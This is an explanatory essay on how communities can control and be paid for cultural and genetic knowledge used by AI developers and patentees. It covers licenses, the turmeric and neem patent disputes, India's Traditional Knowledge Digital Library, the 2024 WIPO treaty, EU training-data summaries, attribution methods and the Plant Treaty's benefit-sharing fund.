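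Local Contexts runs a system of Traditional Knowledge Labels, in which it supplies a set of labels and each community writes its own wording for them. A label can tell users to credit a particular people, or that only women should see an object. The Library of Congress shows such labels beside 1890 wax-cylinder recordings of the Passamaquoddy, a people of Maine and New Brunswick. One of them is "Ma yut monuwasiw," which means "this is not sold." A label warns users and makes it harder for them to claim they didn't know the community's wishes. It isn't a license, and the Passamaquoddy could not sue a record company merely for ignoring it.

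The Data Science Law Lab at the University of Pretoria wrote the Nwulite Obodo license for African language data. The name is Igbo for building up a community. An ordinary open license gives a student in Lagos and a company in California the same rights, but this one has two tiers. Users in Africa and other developing countries get terms close to those of an open license, while users in rich countries must also return a benefit to the community, in money or some other form. The license's weak point is proof of location, because a company can open a subsidiary in a country with the easier terms.

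| Tool | What it asks of users | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Te Hiku's Kaitiakitanga License | Intentions that fit Māori custom, and none of the barred uses | Binds those who accept it to get access |
| Nwulite Obodo license | Credit from all users, and a returned benefit from those in rich countries | Binds those who rely on it, where the holder has rights in the data |
| Traditional Knowledge Labels | Respect for the community's own rules about an item | None alone, though a contract can require users to follow them |
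| CARE principles | Attention to collective benefit and authority | None alone, though institutions can adopt them as policy |

### A developer asks for an archive

Suppose a community radio station holds 400 hours of recordings in a language with 9,000 speakers. They consist of 320 hours of news and interviews, 60 hours of songs that belong to three families, and 20 hours of funeral laments that outsiders should not hear. A developer who wants to train speech recognition offers $20,000 for all of the recordings.

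The station first has to find out what it may license. It probably owns the rights in the sound recordings, but the singers may have rights in their performances, and the families have a say under custom. People who agreed in 1985 to be on the radio did not agree to have their recordings used to train a model. The station's board, if the community accepts its authority, could approve the news, exclude the laments and ask the families about their songs. Two families agree and one declines, so the station adds 40 hours of songs to the 320 hours of news.

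The board could also refuse, and would not have to explain why. Refusal is very effective for tapes in a locked cupboard, because the developer has no other way to get them, but it works badly for the 90 hours that the station has already posted on a video site. For those, the station would first have to learn that the training had happened and then rely on copyright law, which may permit it.

If the board says yes, it needs a written contract. It could start from the *Tangata Whenua Data Privacy & IP Agreement Template*, which New Zealand's Far North District Council offers to Māori communities. The template treats all the cultural data they share as their exclusive intellectual property. For AI, the board would add terms about the model. These might allow speech recognition but forbid voice cloning, require the developer to delete the recordings after training, and ban any transfer of the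 model without consent.

The board should also ask for a free copy of the model. In *Provocation*, Dalal, Hall and Johnson (2024) describe a fictional cultural activist in Vietnam, Thuy, who labels photographs for an AI company. The company pays Thuy once, then puts the model behind a paywall, so Thuy's neighbors must pay for a product that their community's knowledge improved. The researchers based the case on their experience of such projects.

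A year after training, some of the developer's remaining promises are much easier to enforce than others. If the developer starts cloning voices, the station can sue for breach of contract, and a court may award damages or order it to stop. If a family changes its mind about a song, the developer can delete the file and leave it out of the next model, but would have to retrain the current model to remove the song's effect. *Govern the Model, Not Only the Data* (Perry, Boudiaf and colleagues, 2026) treats withdrawal after training as an open problem. The contract should therefore specify who pays for retraining.

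A regulator can go further than a contract and order a company to delete a model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required the photo app Everalbum to delete the face recognition models it had built from users' pictures, after accusing it of deceiving those users. The order worked because one company held the models. If the radio station's developer had put its model online for anyone to download, the station could claim damages from the developer but would have no practical way to get the copies back.

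### Conditions on the model

Consent to training doesn't settle who controls the model afterwards. The Serpentine gallery in London worked with fifteen choirs to build a dataset for an exhibition by the artists Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst. The project appointed a steward for the data and hired legal advisors, and the choirs agreed to the training. But Perry and colleagues report that the choirs have no say over who may adapt the resulting models or what happens to them after the exhibition.

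Keeping the data on site doesn't solve this either. In federated learning, each participant trains on its own computers and sends only the weight changes to a coordinator, who combines them into one model. Google trains its phone keyboard this way. The radio station's tapes would never leave the building, but the coordinator would still own a model that can process the language.

One proposal is a license on the model itself. The research collaboration BigScience released its language model BLOOM in 2022 under a license that lists forbidden uses and requires anyone who passes on the model or a modified version to impose the same limits. A community could attach its own rules this way. But lawyers disagree about whether model weights qualify for copyright. If they don't, the license is only a contract, which doesn't bind someone who gets the file without agreeing to it.

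Another proposal moves the check to the moment of use. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2026) proposes that software compare each user's request with conditions that rights holders have set, and refuse by default. A singer could allow imitations in classrooms and forbid them in advertisements. The five researchers work for Sony AI, whose parent company owns a large music catalog and could sell such permissions. Their system suits requests that name a singer or a song. It has much less to check when a user asks for a lullaby, because the request does not identify any of the lullabies that shaped the model.

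For now, a community has the most control when it holds the model itself. A community that trains its own model or insists on hosting it can let outsiders send audio and receive text without giving them the weights, and can cut them off if they misuse the service. Te Hiku runs its tools this way, but few communities have the money and engineers to do so.

### Consent across the web

Most training data comes from websites whose owners were never asked for permission. Their main way to object is robots.txt, a file format from 1994 that lists the parts of a site automated programs should not visit. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) audited 14,000 web domains that feed common training datasets. In a single year, site owners used robots.txt to put more than 5 percent of the text in C4, a widely used dataset, fully off limits to AI crawlers. Among the most actively maintained sources,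 the share was above 28 percent. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45 percent of the text, so many owners had forbidden in their legal terms what their robots.txt files still allowed.

Complying with these files is voluntary in most places. Hutiri and colleagues cite studies that found crawlers ignoring them, rarely checking them, or posing as other programs that had permission. Crawlers seem to comply less as the instructions get stricter. Researchers also found hundreds of millions of items with copyright or do-not-scrape notices in CommonPool, a large dataset of images and captions. Opt-outs have more legal force in the European Union. Copyright owners there can use machine-readable means to reserve their rights against commercial data mining, and a developer who mines the material anyway loses the copyright exception that would otherwise allow it.

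Hutiri and colleagues object to opt-outs even when developers respect them. A photographer would have to find every copy of every picture, on sites that other people run, and then repeat the work for each new AI company. An opt-out also comes too late for models that have already learned from the pictures, and for later models trained on those models' output. They conclude that, in practice, an opt-out system includes everyone.

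The person who objects may also not have written the material. A website's owner controls robots.txt, so a forum's owner can block crawlers against its members' wishes or admit them for a fee. Reddit reportedly licensed its users' posts to Google in 2024 for about $60 million a year. Its users had agreed to terms that allowed this, but nobody had asked them about AI.

In June 2025 Creative Commons, whose licenses cover much of the web's freely shared material, proposed CC Signals as a middle way between blocking crawlers and letting them take everything. The owner of a collection could ask AI developers to give credit, contribute money or other support, or keep the resulting AI system open. In October 2026 Creative Commons still wrote that the signals "will offer" a range of preferences, so there is no record of how developers respond to them. Perry and colleagues point out that such a signal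 binds only those who choose to honor it. It could matter more if a government made honoring it a condition of public contracts, or if courts treated it as a valid reservation of rights.

### Where permission stops being practical

Asking permission first works when the material has clear limits and a recognized person can answer the request. The radio station meets both conditions, as does a clan with known elders, and the Nagoya Protocol relies on them when it requires consent for traditional knowledge. The open web meets neither condition. If a developer needed one minute to request permission for each of three billion pages, the requests would take about 5,700 years without a break, and most would go to addresses that no longer work.

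Wikipedia lies between the two. It has a community with working procedures, but its volunteers have already given permission to reuse their text to anyone who credits them and shares adaptations on the same terms. They can't take that permission back. The Wikimedia Foundation has no right to refuse this reuse either, but it has some bargaining power because it can limit heavy use of its servers and sells large companies a faster service.

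A developer could therefore have to ask permission wherever an archive, tribe or publisher has announced itself, and pay without asking permission for everyone else's material. The boundary would need to be drawn carefully, because a community with no website or register entry might still have clear rules about its songs, and a developer should not profit from the fact that the community hasn't announced itself.

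### Objections from culture and research

The more people must agree to a use, the more easily one of them can stop it. Ganalbingu law required consensus among all the traditional owners before anyone could mass-produce the painting. If other communities applied that rule to everything they hold, a young musician might be unable to rework an inherited song, and a linguist might never hear it. Critics of cultural property have long worried that it freezes culture in this way. Anyon-Peters reports a similar concern from the legal scholar Jessica Lai, who asks how "Māori" a new work must be to count as a taonga work, and whether its maker must be Māori. A commission that answered such questions strictly would penalize artists who mix traditions.

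Restrictions can also limit research. The Navajo Nation has had a moratorium on genetic research since 2002, and its members have missed whatever benefits such studies might have brought. Speakers of a language without usable recordings may end up with worse speech tools, or with tools that a distant company built from poor data.

When communities refuse to take part in research, the past conduct of researchers is often the cause. Arizona State University collected blood from the Havasupai, a people who live in the Grand Canyon, for a study of diabetes. Scientists then used the samples to study schizophrenia and the tribe's origins, and the origins research contradicted the tribe's own account of where it came from. In 2010 the university paid $700,000 to settle the dispute and returned the samples. The Havasupai had agreed to the diabetes study, and would have had less reason to distrust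 later research if someone had asked their permission for the new uses.

The designer Johnson Whitehira, whom Anyon-Peters quotes, adds that careless outside use of Māori designs can dilute a small culture, whereas Māori who take up photography don't change photography much. Whitehira favors exchange between cultures and thinks it makes protection more necessary.

Communities can also avoid most of the delay by deciding in advance which uses to allow. The Ganalbingu approved whole classes of use, so a publisher could print a painting in an art book without a clan meeting. The radio station could publish standard terms for its news recordings so that researchers could start at once, and still decide on each request for the songs. It would also have to decide what happens when its small staff doesn't reply. After sixty days without an answer, a linguist might be free to use the news recordings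 on the standard terms, but would still need the station's permission to use the laments.

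## Finding out what was used

The radio station can hold a developer to its terms only if it learns that the developer used its recordings. A court won't award damages for copying that nobody can prove, and a company that owes compensation under a liability rule has to know whom to pay. Some schemes avoid the problem by charging all large companies regardless of what they used, but the rest need a record connecting a product to its sources.

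Most of the experience with such records comes from patents. Patent applicants have to describe their inventions in a public document, so anyone can compare them with what a community already knew. Two disputes over Indian plants in the 1990s showed how well this comparison works and how long it can take.

### The turmeric patent

Two scientists at the University of Mississippi received the US patent on healing wounds with turmeric on March 28, 1995. India's Council of Scientific and Industrial Research (not the South African CSIR that patented hoodia) set out to overturn it. Indian families had put turmeric on cuts for centuries, but that alone could not invalidate the patent, because US law at the time counted foreign knowledge against a patent only if somebody had patented it or described it in print, as *A Case Study of Turmeric and Neem Patent Revocation and Thereafter* explains. Congress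 removed that limit for applications filed from March 2013.

The council therefore searched libraries and found 32 references, some in Sanskrit, Hindi and Urdu. They included printed editions of classical medical works, a 1953 paper in an Indian medical journal, and a 1986 magazine article called "Haldi Can Heal" (haldi is Hindi for turmeric). On October 28, 1996, the council asked the US patent office to re-examine the patent.

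The examiner rejected all six claims. The inventors replied that the old texts described a paste, while their patent covered a powder, which the body might absorb differently. The examiner found the two equivalent for healing wounds. The inventors then narrowed their claims to surgical wounds that fail to heal, and the examiner rejected those too. Rediff's *Why CSIR won the battle of Haldi*, which reprints the council's own statement, dates the rejection of the six claims to August 13, 1997. The final order followed on April 21, 1998, three years after the grant.

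The council won fairly quickly because it had staff who could read the texts and the money to argue the case. The main lesson of *India's Traditional Knowledge Digital Library and the Politics of Patent Classifications* (Fredriksson, 2021) is that the examiners could not reasonably have found those sources by themselves. A people who had never written down their remedies would have had no texts to send to Washington.

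### The neem patent

European patent law also counts unwritten use anywhere in the world, which ought to help such a people. The neem case tested how much this rule helps. Farmers have long used oil from the seeds of neem, an Indian tree, against pests. In December 1990 the US Department of Agriculture and the chemical company W.R. Grace applied for a European patent on a way of using neem oil to control fungi on plants. The main claim covered a spray containing 0.1 to 10 percent of the extracted oil and an emulsifier, which lets oil mix with water. The European Patent Office granted the patent in September 1994.

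A Green member of the European Parliament, an Indian research foundation and an international federation of organic farmers opposed the patent in June 1995, arguing that Indians had used neem against fungi for centuries. But the evidence that first persuaded the office came from field trials with farmers in western India in 1985 and 1986. Abhay Phadke, who ran an Indian company selling a neem fungicide, testified about the trials in May 2000 and gave the concentrations used. The office ruled that the trials had already made the method public, and revoked the patent.

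The owners appealed. They objected that few people can recall dates and figures after ten years or more, that Phadke had not submitted the notebooks behind his testimony, and that he had not named a single farmer. In the European Patent Office's *T 0416/01* (2005), the appeal board settled the case on a single scientific paper from 1981, so it never decided whether these objections were right. In that paper, two Indian researchers reported that neem oil strongly inhibited mildew spores. The paper didn't name the solvent used to extract the oil or mention an emulsifier, so the patented method was technically new. But the board thought any skilled chemist would routinely have tried both, so the method lacked an inventive step.

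*Freeing the Free Tree* (Bullard 2005), a briefing by one of the opponents, presented the case as a victory won on affidavits and testimony. Bullard wrote it before the board published its reasons, which rest on the printed paper. Udai Pratap Singh, who co-wrote that paper, waited outside the hearing room for a day and a half in 2000 to testify, but nobody called him in.

The final ruling came on March 8, 2005, almost ten years after the opposition was filed. The patent stayed in force until then because an appeal suspends a revocation. Bullard counted 65 neem patent applications at the European office, of which 22 had succeeded. The ruling ended one patent and gave Indian farmers no money.

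### India's library for patent examiners

According to GISWatch's *The digital protection of traditional knowledge*, an expert group estimated around the year 2000 that patent offices were granting about 2,000 patents a year linked to Indian medicine. India could not afford to challenge them one at a time. A government export agency spent about $1 million on legal fees to overturn a few claims in a single American patent on basmati rice.

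India set up the Traditional Knowledge Digital Library in 2001 so that patent examiners could find the old texts before granting a patent. Specialists in Indian medicine read a printed work and enter each remedy on a standard form. They match the traditional names of plants and illnesses to modern ones and add a classification code. An examiner in Munich can then search in German for turmeric and wounds, and see the entry beside a scan of the original page. The project also changed the international patent classification, which had one subgroup for medicinal plants and now has 207.

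The Indian Patent Office's *PCT Minimum Documentation* (2018) reported that the library contained 297,183 remedies and practices from 150 books. It now has more than 520,000, and eighteen patent offices can use it, according to CSIR's *India and Brazil Sign TKDL Access Agreement* (2026). Offices pay nothing but must sign an agreement. They may use the contents only to decide on patents, and may show an entry to an applicant only when it bears on the application. Their duty of confidentiality continues after the agreement ends.

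Since 2009 the council has also searched for doubtful patent applications and sent evidence to the offices handling them. In 2015 it challenged a British company's European application for a hair-loss treatment made of turmeric, pine bark and green tea (BioSpectrum, *India foils UK company's bid to patent use of turmeric*, 2015). The council says that offices or applicants have revoked, rejected, amended, withdrawn or abandoned more than 375 applications because of the library.

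That figure needs care because an amended application may still become a patent, and applicants abandon applications for many reasons. Of the 324 cases in an earlier count on the council's page *Traditional Knowledge Digital Library Unit (TKDL)*, about a third arose at India's own patent office and only 29 in the United States. The total averages about 23 cases a year, or roughly one in a hundred of the patents that had alarmed the expert group.

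The library's larger effect may be to discourage people from applying at all. *Ex-ante Information Provision and Innovation* (Choudhury and Khanna, 2015) examines 11,262 herbal patents, taking advantage of the European patent office getting access to the library before the American one. Filing patterns changed in 2005 in Europe and in 2010 in the United States. European applicants also moved from purely herbal mixtures toward combinations of herbs and synthetic compounds, while American applicants did not at that time. This is good evidence that the library changed behavior, but the European shift came slightly before examiners there began using a partial version, so something else may have contributed.

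The shift toward combinations also shows the method's limit, because a company that adds a synthetic ingredient to an old remedy can still get a patent without owing the healers anything.

### Whether a library also helps copiers

A searchable collection of remedies is useful to anyone looking for a product. An early article by Jayaraman quotes the campaigner Devinder Sharma, who said language barriers had protected India's knowledge until the state offered it to drug companies "on a readily accessible digital platter." M. D. Nair, a patent consultant, objected that the library could not stop patents on new uses and would benefit India only if companies agreed to share their profits. V. K. Gupta, who ran the project, replied that nobody would get access until there were legal safeguards.

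India kept to that for about twenty years, but in August 2022 the cabinet decided to sell subscriptions to the library to companies, researchers and others, starting with users in India. PMIndia's *Cabinet approves widening access of the Traditional Knowledge Digital Library (TKDL) database* describes this as a way to encourage new businesses and research. The announcement doesn't mention paying healers. Indian manufacturers may gain the most. *An Indian Path to Biocapital* describes how they simplify classical remedies for mass production and seek patents on the results, while the state protects the originals as a common resource.

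The harm is smaller than the critics feared, because the library's contents come from books that anyone can buy. The danger is much greater for knowledge that a community has never published. Putting a secret remedy in a database might defeat a later patent, but it would also end the secrecy that gave the community control. WIPO's guide to documenting traditional knowledge does not recommend documentation for its own sake, and urges caution with anything confidential. Fredriksson adds that a database can separate knowledge from its setting and dispossess the people it came from.

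A register of works used in AI training would carry the same risk if it held copies of the works, because another developer could train on them. It would be safer if it held only titles, owners and digital fingerprints, which are short codes calculated from a file that let someone recognize a copy without having the original.

### Disclosure under the 2024 treaty

Patent offices have to search India's library themselves. The treaty that WIPO's members adopted on May 24, 2024 would make applicants supply some of the information. Under Article 2, this duty covers only inventions "based on" genetic resources or on traditional knowledge associated with them. The resource or knowledge must have been necessary for the invention, which must also depend on the resource's specific properties or on the knowledge. A company might therefore argue that a traditional remedy only suggested where to look,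 and that its chemists would have found the compound anyway.

Under Article 3, an applicant must disclose a plant's country of origin or, if they don't know it, the source, such as a gene bank. For traditional knowledge, they must name the Indigenous people or local community that provided it or, failing that, a source such as a scientific article. An applicant who knows none of this must sign a declaration saying so. Governments may not require their patent offices to check whether these disclosures are true.

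Article 5 requires governments to give applicants a chance to correct an omission, unless there was fraud. It also bars them from canceling a patent solely because of a missing disclosure, though they may impose sanctions after the grant if the applicant intended to deceive. Article 4 exempts applications filed before the treaty takes effect in a country.

No article of the treaty requires anyone to obtain consent or share benefits, but disclosure can help with both. Peru, for example, could search published patents for its own plants and then check whether the companies had the licenses that its law requires. The treaty would also have helped with the turmeric patent, at least by prompting the examiner to look for Indian sources.

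The treaty takes effect three months after fifteen members join. By July 2026 Malawi, Uganda, Albania and Peru had joined, and the Philippines had been preparing to join since at least January 2025, according to its patent office, IPOPHL (2025). ABS Canada reported signs that several other countries were getting ready, but no strong interest among industrialized ones. The United States opposes the treaty and has led resistance to amending the Patent Cooperation Treaty to make room for the disclosure in international applications. American companies would still have to make the disclosure when seeking patents in countries that had joined.

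The treaty may do little about remedies that reach a chemist through an AI model. The chemist could honestly declare that the community is unknown. Because the treaty counts "any source" from which an applicant obtained the knowledge, the chemist might also comply by naming the model. Article 8 provides for a review that would cover new technologies, but only four years after the treaty takes effect. Even if the fifteenth member needed to bring the treaty into effect had joined at the start of December 2026, the review would not begin until 2031.

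### What the EU makes developers publish

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content, using a form the European Commission issued in July 2025. Developers have until August 2027 to do this for models already on the market when the rule took effect.

The form asks for the amount of data only in broad ranges, which for text are under a billion tokens, one billion to ten trillion, and more than ten trillion. The developer has to name the large public datasets it used and state whether it used customers' data or text generated by other models. It also has to state whether it licensed material from rights holders, but not from whom. For material scraped from the web, it lists the top 10 percent of domains by the amount of content they supplied. Small companies list the top 5 percent or 1,000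 domains, whichever is fewer.

A national newspaper would probably find its web address on such a list and could use that to demand a license or sue. The radio station's small website might not make the top 10 percent, and the 90 hours of recordings it posted on a video site would appear, if at all, under the video site's name. A list ranked by quantity is therefore most useful to large publishers and least likely to include the communities with the least material online.

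The summary also describes sources rather than individual works, so a novelist cannot use it to check for a particular book. The Commission checks that developers have met the requirement but does not review the training data work by work. Like the patent treaty, the rule depends mostly on users reporting truthfully what they took.

### Estimating which data shaped an output

Even a complete list of the training data would not show which works mattered to a given output. Researchers try to estimate this with training data attribution, which measures how the output would change if the developer had left out a certain text. The surest way to find out is to train the model again without the text. *Training Data Attribution (TDA)* (Cheng, Bae and colleagues, 2024) describes a project in which researchers trained more than 100,000 small networks on different parts of a dataset for this purpose.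 Training a large language model that many times would be unaffordable.

A cheaper method reuses the slopes from training. Each text pushed the model's weights in some direction. If a push in that direction also makes the output more likely, the text probably contributed to it. In its standard form the estimate is

influence of text i on an output ≈ g_output · H⁻¹ · g_i

where g_i is the slope of the loss on text i, g_output is the slope of the loss on the output, and H⁻¹ corrects for how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Researchers call this an influence function. The expensive part is g_i, because someone has to calculate it for every text in the training data, which costs about as much as training the model.

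The developer has to do that only once if it keeps the results. Cheng and colleagues worked out that a developer could compress each slope to about 16,000 numbers. For 60 billion passages of text, that comes to about a million billion numbers, or roughly a petabyte, which a large company can store. Each new output would then need only a search through the stored numbers. But compression loses accuracy, and in 2024 there was no good way to measure how much on a large model. Cheng and colleagues expected accurate attribution for leading models between 2026 and 2029.

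Google researchers have since made partial progress with a method called TrackStar, presented at a conference in 2025. It searched all 160 billion tokens used to train a model with eight billion weights. Meta's Llama 3, released in 2024, had learned from about 15 trillion tokens, nearly a hundred times as many. When a model stated a fact, TrackStar was better than an ordinary keyword search at finding the pages that had influenced the model, but worse at finding pages that contained the fact. Some of the influential pages only reinforced common names or typical kinds of answers. The pages that influenced the model and the pages that contained the fact overlapped more as models grew. Where they differ, a payment scheme would have to choose between paying the people who recorded a fact and paying the people whose writing made the model likely to state it.

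Tracing exact copies is much easier. In April 2025 the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, released OLMoTrace, which searches trillions of tokens of training data in a few seconds to find passages that appear word for word in a model's answer. This is possible because the institute publishes the data behind its models, which most companies keep secret. A match shows that the words were in the data, but not that the model would have answered differently without them.

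People without the training data can only test the model itself, for example by checking whether it predicts a text unusually well. In 2025 a team led by Jamie Hayes of Google DeepMind tried a strong version of this test, which compares the model with many others trained for the purpose. Given one text that the model had been trained on and one that it hadn't, the test would pick out the first less than 70 percent of the time in realistic conditions, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

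Better methods will improve some of these figures, but they won't settle how to divide the credit. Suppose that two websites carry the same lullaby, and either would have been enough for the model to learn it. If each site is scored by what changes when it is removed, both score zero, although the model would not know the song without both. The Shapley value, from game theory, solves this by averaging what each site adds over every order in which the sites could have joined the data. Whichever comes first gets all the credit, so over both orders each site gets half. But an exact calculation requires training a separate model on every combination of sources, and 30 sources have more than a billion combinations. The developer can only approximate the result, and would also choose the method for doing so.

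### Keeping the record before training

Because it is so hard to tell from a finished model what went into it, it makes sense to record use when it happens. The WHO, the UN's health agency, and Knowledge Ecology International (KEI), a group that campaigns on access to medicines, discussed this on September 22, 2026, at an event alongside WIPO's talks. Margo Bagley warned there that AI may hide the contributions of knowledge holders, a risk that is greatest for knowledge already in a model. KEI's director, James Love, presented two draft WHO papers on databases of traditional medicine, which examine, among other difficulties, how to protect a community's rights in several countries at once. Love proposed federated data governance, in which separate holders keep their own data under common rules, along with benefit-sharing arrangements suited to each case.

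A community that ran its own database could require users to register, and would then know who had consulted which remedy and when. A drug company would find it hard to deny having seen an entry that it opened a year before filing a patent. This doesn't help with knowledge that is available elsewhere, such as remedies already in published books.

### Claims that a record can support

The records that have helped authors get money mostly show how a company obtained their work. In the Anthropic settlement, the authors' lawyers relied on the catalogs of pirated books the company had downloaded. They didn't have to show that any novel had shaped any answer. Requiring developers to keep such records and open them to a court or an auditor would do more for most rights holders than better attribution.

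Exact copies in a model's output can also support a claim. In November 2025 a court in Munich ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, a German collecting society, over the lyrics of nine well-known songs. ChatGPT had reproduced much of the lyrics in reply to simple requests, and the court held that the model itself contained copies of them. The lullaby would be harder to protect in this way even if a model reproduced every line, because proof of copying doesn't give anyone a copyright. Operators can also log a chatbot's web searches, and those logs could be the basis for a payment for each page used.

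Attribution scores may be good enough to divide money that a company has already agreed to pay, as long as the recipients accept the method. They are too uncertain to prove in court that a company owes a particular person 0.3 percent of its revenue. They also can't establish wrongdoing, since the scores don't measure whether the developer had permission.

The law can also shift the burden of proof to the AI developer. In December 2025 French senators introduced a bill under which a court would presume that a developer had used a protected work if there were signs making this likely, and the developer would have to prove otherwise. This is fairer than asking a singer to prove what a secret dataset contains, because the developer has the data. But the presumption covers only whether the developer used the work, so the singer would still have to show how much the use was worth.

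## Choosing what triggers a payment

If the law makes payment depend on use, a singer has to prove that a developer used their song. Lawmakers can avoid this by tying payment to something easier to observe. Schemes for genetic resources have tried three triggers: obtaining the material, selling a product made from it, and being a company of a certain size in an industry that relies on it. Negotiators started with obtaining the material in the 1992 biodiversity convention and have moved, though not steadily, toward company size. Each step removed some of the tracing that the earlier rule required.

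### A contract for every sample

According to *Access and benefit sharing biological materials for machines*, a paper by the legal scholars Lawson, Englezos and Rourke (2025), the drafters of the Convention on Biological Diversity had a particular deal in mind. In 1991 the American drug company Merck paid Costa Rica's National Biodiversity Institute about $1 million, and promised technology and royalties, in return for samples from the country's forests. The Nagoya Protocol of 2010 set out a procedure for making such deals.

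1. **Consent.** The university applies to the authority that Kenya has chosen for this purpose and asks for prior informed consent. If it also wants to use what a community knows about the shrub, the community has to agree too.
2. **Agreed terms.** The two sides sign a contract. It says what research the university may do, who else may receive samples, and what happens if an academic study turns into a commercial one. It also sets the benefits, which may be a fee, a royalty, training or joint authorship.
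3. **Permit.** Kenya issues a written permit, which proves that it gave consent and agreed terms.
4. **Certificate.** Kenya posts the permit on the ABS Clearing-House, a website that the convention's secretariat runs. The posted permit then counts in every member country as a certificate that the university obtained the shrub legally.
5. **Checkpoint.** Germany must have at least one office that asks users for this evidence. In the European Union, researchers declare it when they receive outside funding, and companies when a product reaches its final stage of development.

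Access therefore triggers the duty to negotiate, and the contract sets when any money is due. India's environment ministry reported in November 2025 that only 34 countries had issued certificates, about 6,300 in total, and that more than half were Indian. Van Vooren and Gevrenova found $54 million in national reports, which is less than $9,000 per certificate. This is a rough figure because the two counts cover different years and contracts, but it suggests that most contracts bring in very little.

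Access is a poor time to set a price because nobody yet knows whether a plant is worth anything. A country that asks for a large fee may lose the project, and one that settles for a royalty usually gets nothing, since few samples become products. The San, for example, negotiated their percentages before anyone had shown that hoodia worked.

The procedure also burdens people who will never sell anything. A biologist who only wants to describe a new beetle may need the same consent as a drug company, although the protocol encourages governments to simplify the rules for noncommercial research. In 2018 more than 170 scientists from 35 countries backed an article in *Science* arguing that access laws were obstructing research on species the convention was supposed to protect. Lawson and colleagues cite several studies suggesting that national access laws have reduced sample collection, and they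 point to the cost and complexity of complying.

Much of this evidence comes from scientists and companies that dislike the rules, and there are few good measurements of the delay. But a simple example shows how waiting for permits could use up most of a project's time. A doctoral student with three years of funding who needs samples from four countries, and waits six months for each permit in turn, would have one year left for research.

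### The gap that sequence data opened

The protocol defines genetic resources as material, and on the usual reading that excludes digital sequence information. A company anywhere can therefore copy a useful gene from the Kenyan shrub's published sequence without asking Kenya. Edward Hammond, a researcher who campaigns on benefit-sharing, reported in 2019 that the American company Regeneron had developed an Ebola treatment using the published genetic sequence of a virus from Guinea, without needing the virus itself or a contract with Guinea.

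Some countries responded by extending their access laws to data. That made work harder for researchers, who may compare thousands of sequences from dozens of countries in one afternoon. In 2022 the convention's members conceded that tracing all such data "is not practical" (quoted in Lawson and colleagues). Access cannot trigger a payment if nobody can trace the data. The members went on to design the Cali Fund, which asks for money from companies above a certain size in industries that use sequence data, regardless of which sequences they used.

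### The Plant Treaty's shared pool

Crop breeders faced the problem with separate contracts much earlier. Breeders at CIMMYT, an international research center in Mexico, developed the Veery wheats from 51 parent varieties that came from 26 countries. If each country had to consent, a similar new wheat would need 26 negotiations, and any one government could block it.

The Plant Treaty of 2001 replaced these negotiations with a common pool. It covers 35 groups of crops, including wheat, rice and potatoes, and 29 species of animal forage, but not soybeans or tomatoes. The treaty has 155 members, according to *Summary of the Eleventh Session of the Governing Body* (Tsioumani, Muzurakis and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Earth Negotiations Bulletin.

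Anyone who wants seed from the pool for research or breeding signs the same contract, the Standard Material Transfer Agreement, and gets the seed for free or for a small handling fee. The country that supplied the seed gives up any claim of its own. Payments under the contract go into a Benefit-sharing Fund, which supports farmers and conservation projects in developing countries. This leaves the supplier little reason to pursue users who don't pay, so the contract lets the FAO enforce the terms on behalf of the pool.

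No payment is due until the recipient sells something, and the sale must meet two conditions. The product has to be seed or other planting material that incorporates what the recipient took from the pool, so bread and flour don't count. And other breeders must be unable to use the product freely for further breeding. If both conditions hold, the company owes 1.1 percent of its sales of the product, less 30 percent:

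1.1% × (1 − 0.30) = 0.77%

Suppose a company sells $50 million of wheat seed a year, including $10 million from a variety it bred from an Ethiopian wheat in the pool. If the company has patented the variety and forbids others to breed from it, it owes the fund $77,000 a year. If it has protected the variety with plant breeders' rights, a weaker form of protection that lets competitors breed from it, it owes nothing, and the contract only encourages it to pay voluntarily.

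Negotiators had a sensible reason to exempt varieties that stay open to other breeders. They regarded this openness as a benefit in itself, since it makes the improved material available to everyone. They wanted money only from companies that took material from the shared pool and then restricted access to the result.

The contract also lets a company pay 0.5 percent of its sales of everything from the same crop instead, whether or not a given variety contains pool material and whether or not others may breed from it. The wheat company would then owe $250,000, more than three times as much, but it would no longer have to work out which of its varieties descend from the Ethiopian wheat. Only a company with many patented varieties from the pool would save money this way.

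### How seed companies avoid paying

The contract dates from 2006, and the first compulsory payment came in 2018, when Nunhems, the vegetable seed business of the German company Bayer, paid about $119,000. Spain, speaking for the European members in November 2025, said that compulsory payments by users made up only 2 percent of contributions to the fund. The rest comes mostly from governments. The fund's latest round paid for 28 projects costing $11 million in total. At 2 percent, compulsory payments by users would have covered about $220,000 of that.

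The private sector made no voluntary contributions in 2024 or 2025. Tsioumani and colleagues report that a draft resolution noted this, and that delegates agreed to delete the sentence after the United States proposed the deletion.

Some of the shortfall arises because breeding a new variety often takes a decade or more. Companies can also avoid the duty easily and legally. They can use breeders' rights instead of patents, breed from their own collections or from commercial varieties that other breeders have already improved, or read a published sequence and edit the same trait into their own plants without signing for any seed. These choices are often good business anyway, so a company may owe the fund nothing without having tried to avoid payment.

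When a company uses pool material, only that company knows the pedigree of its seed. Sales are much easier to observe than access, but this contract still requires somebody to trace the seed being sold to the material that was accessed.

### Lima

In 2013, the treaty's members began trying to raise more money from users. Their talks collapsed in 2019, but after fourteen meetings of a working group, they hoped to finish in Lima in November 2025.

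Most developing countries wanted to end the option of paying only when a particular product sells, and instead require all users to subscribe to the pool and pay a share of their seed sales each year. Many developed countries wanted to keep that option, called single access, alongside the subscription, arguing that it would attract more users. Some of the regions' proposed rates differed by a factor of ten.

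Two other disputes made a deal harder to reach. Developed countries wanted more crops in the pool, and one proposal would have added every plant genetic resource for food and agriculture. Many developing countries were reluctant to hand over more seed when the existing pool had earned them almost nothing. They also wanted compulsory payments for using sequence data, but some developed countries said the treaty didn't cover that data.

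On the last evening the Swiss chair, Alwin Kopše, offered a compromise. Members would adopt a revised contract at once but settle its payment rates and thresholds, the list of crops and the treatment of sequence data later. Developing countries refused. *Seed Treaty* (Ramakrishnan and Fernandez Pradel, 2025), written for Third World Network, says the proposal clearly favored developed countries. Delegates had received a complex legal text in English only, with almost no time to read it. Switzerland replied that the working group had been open and transparent for twelve years. The United States said it had no mandate to continue the process unless members adopted the contract.

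The session ended just after midnight on November 30 with no agreement. Members only took note of the chair's proposal, so the 2006 contract still applies, with its exemption and rates. They could not agree on a fundraising target either.

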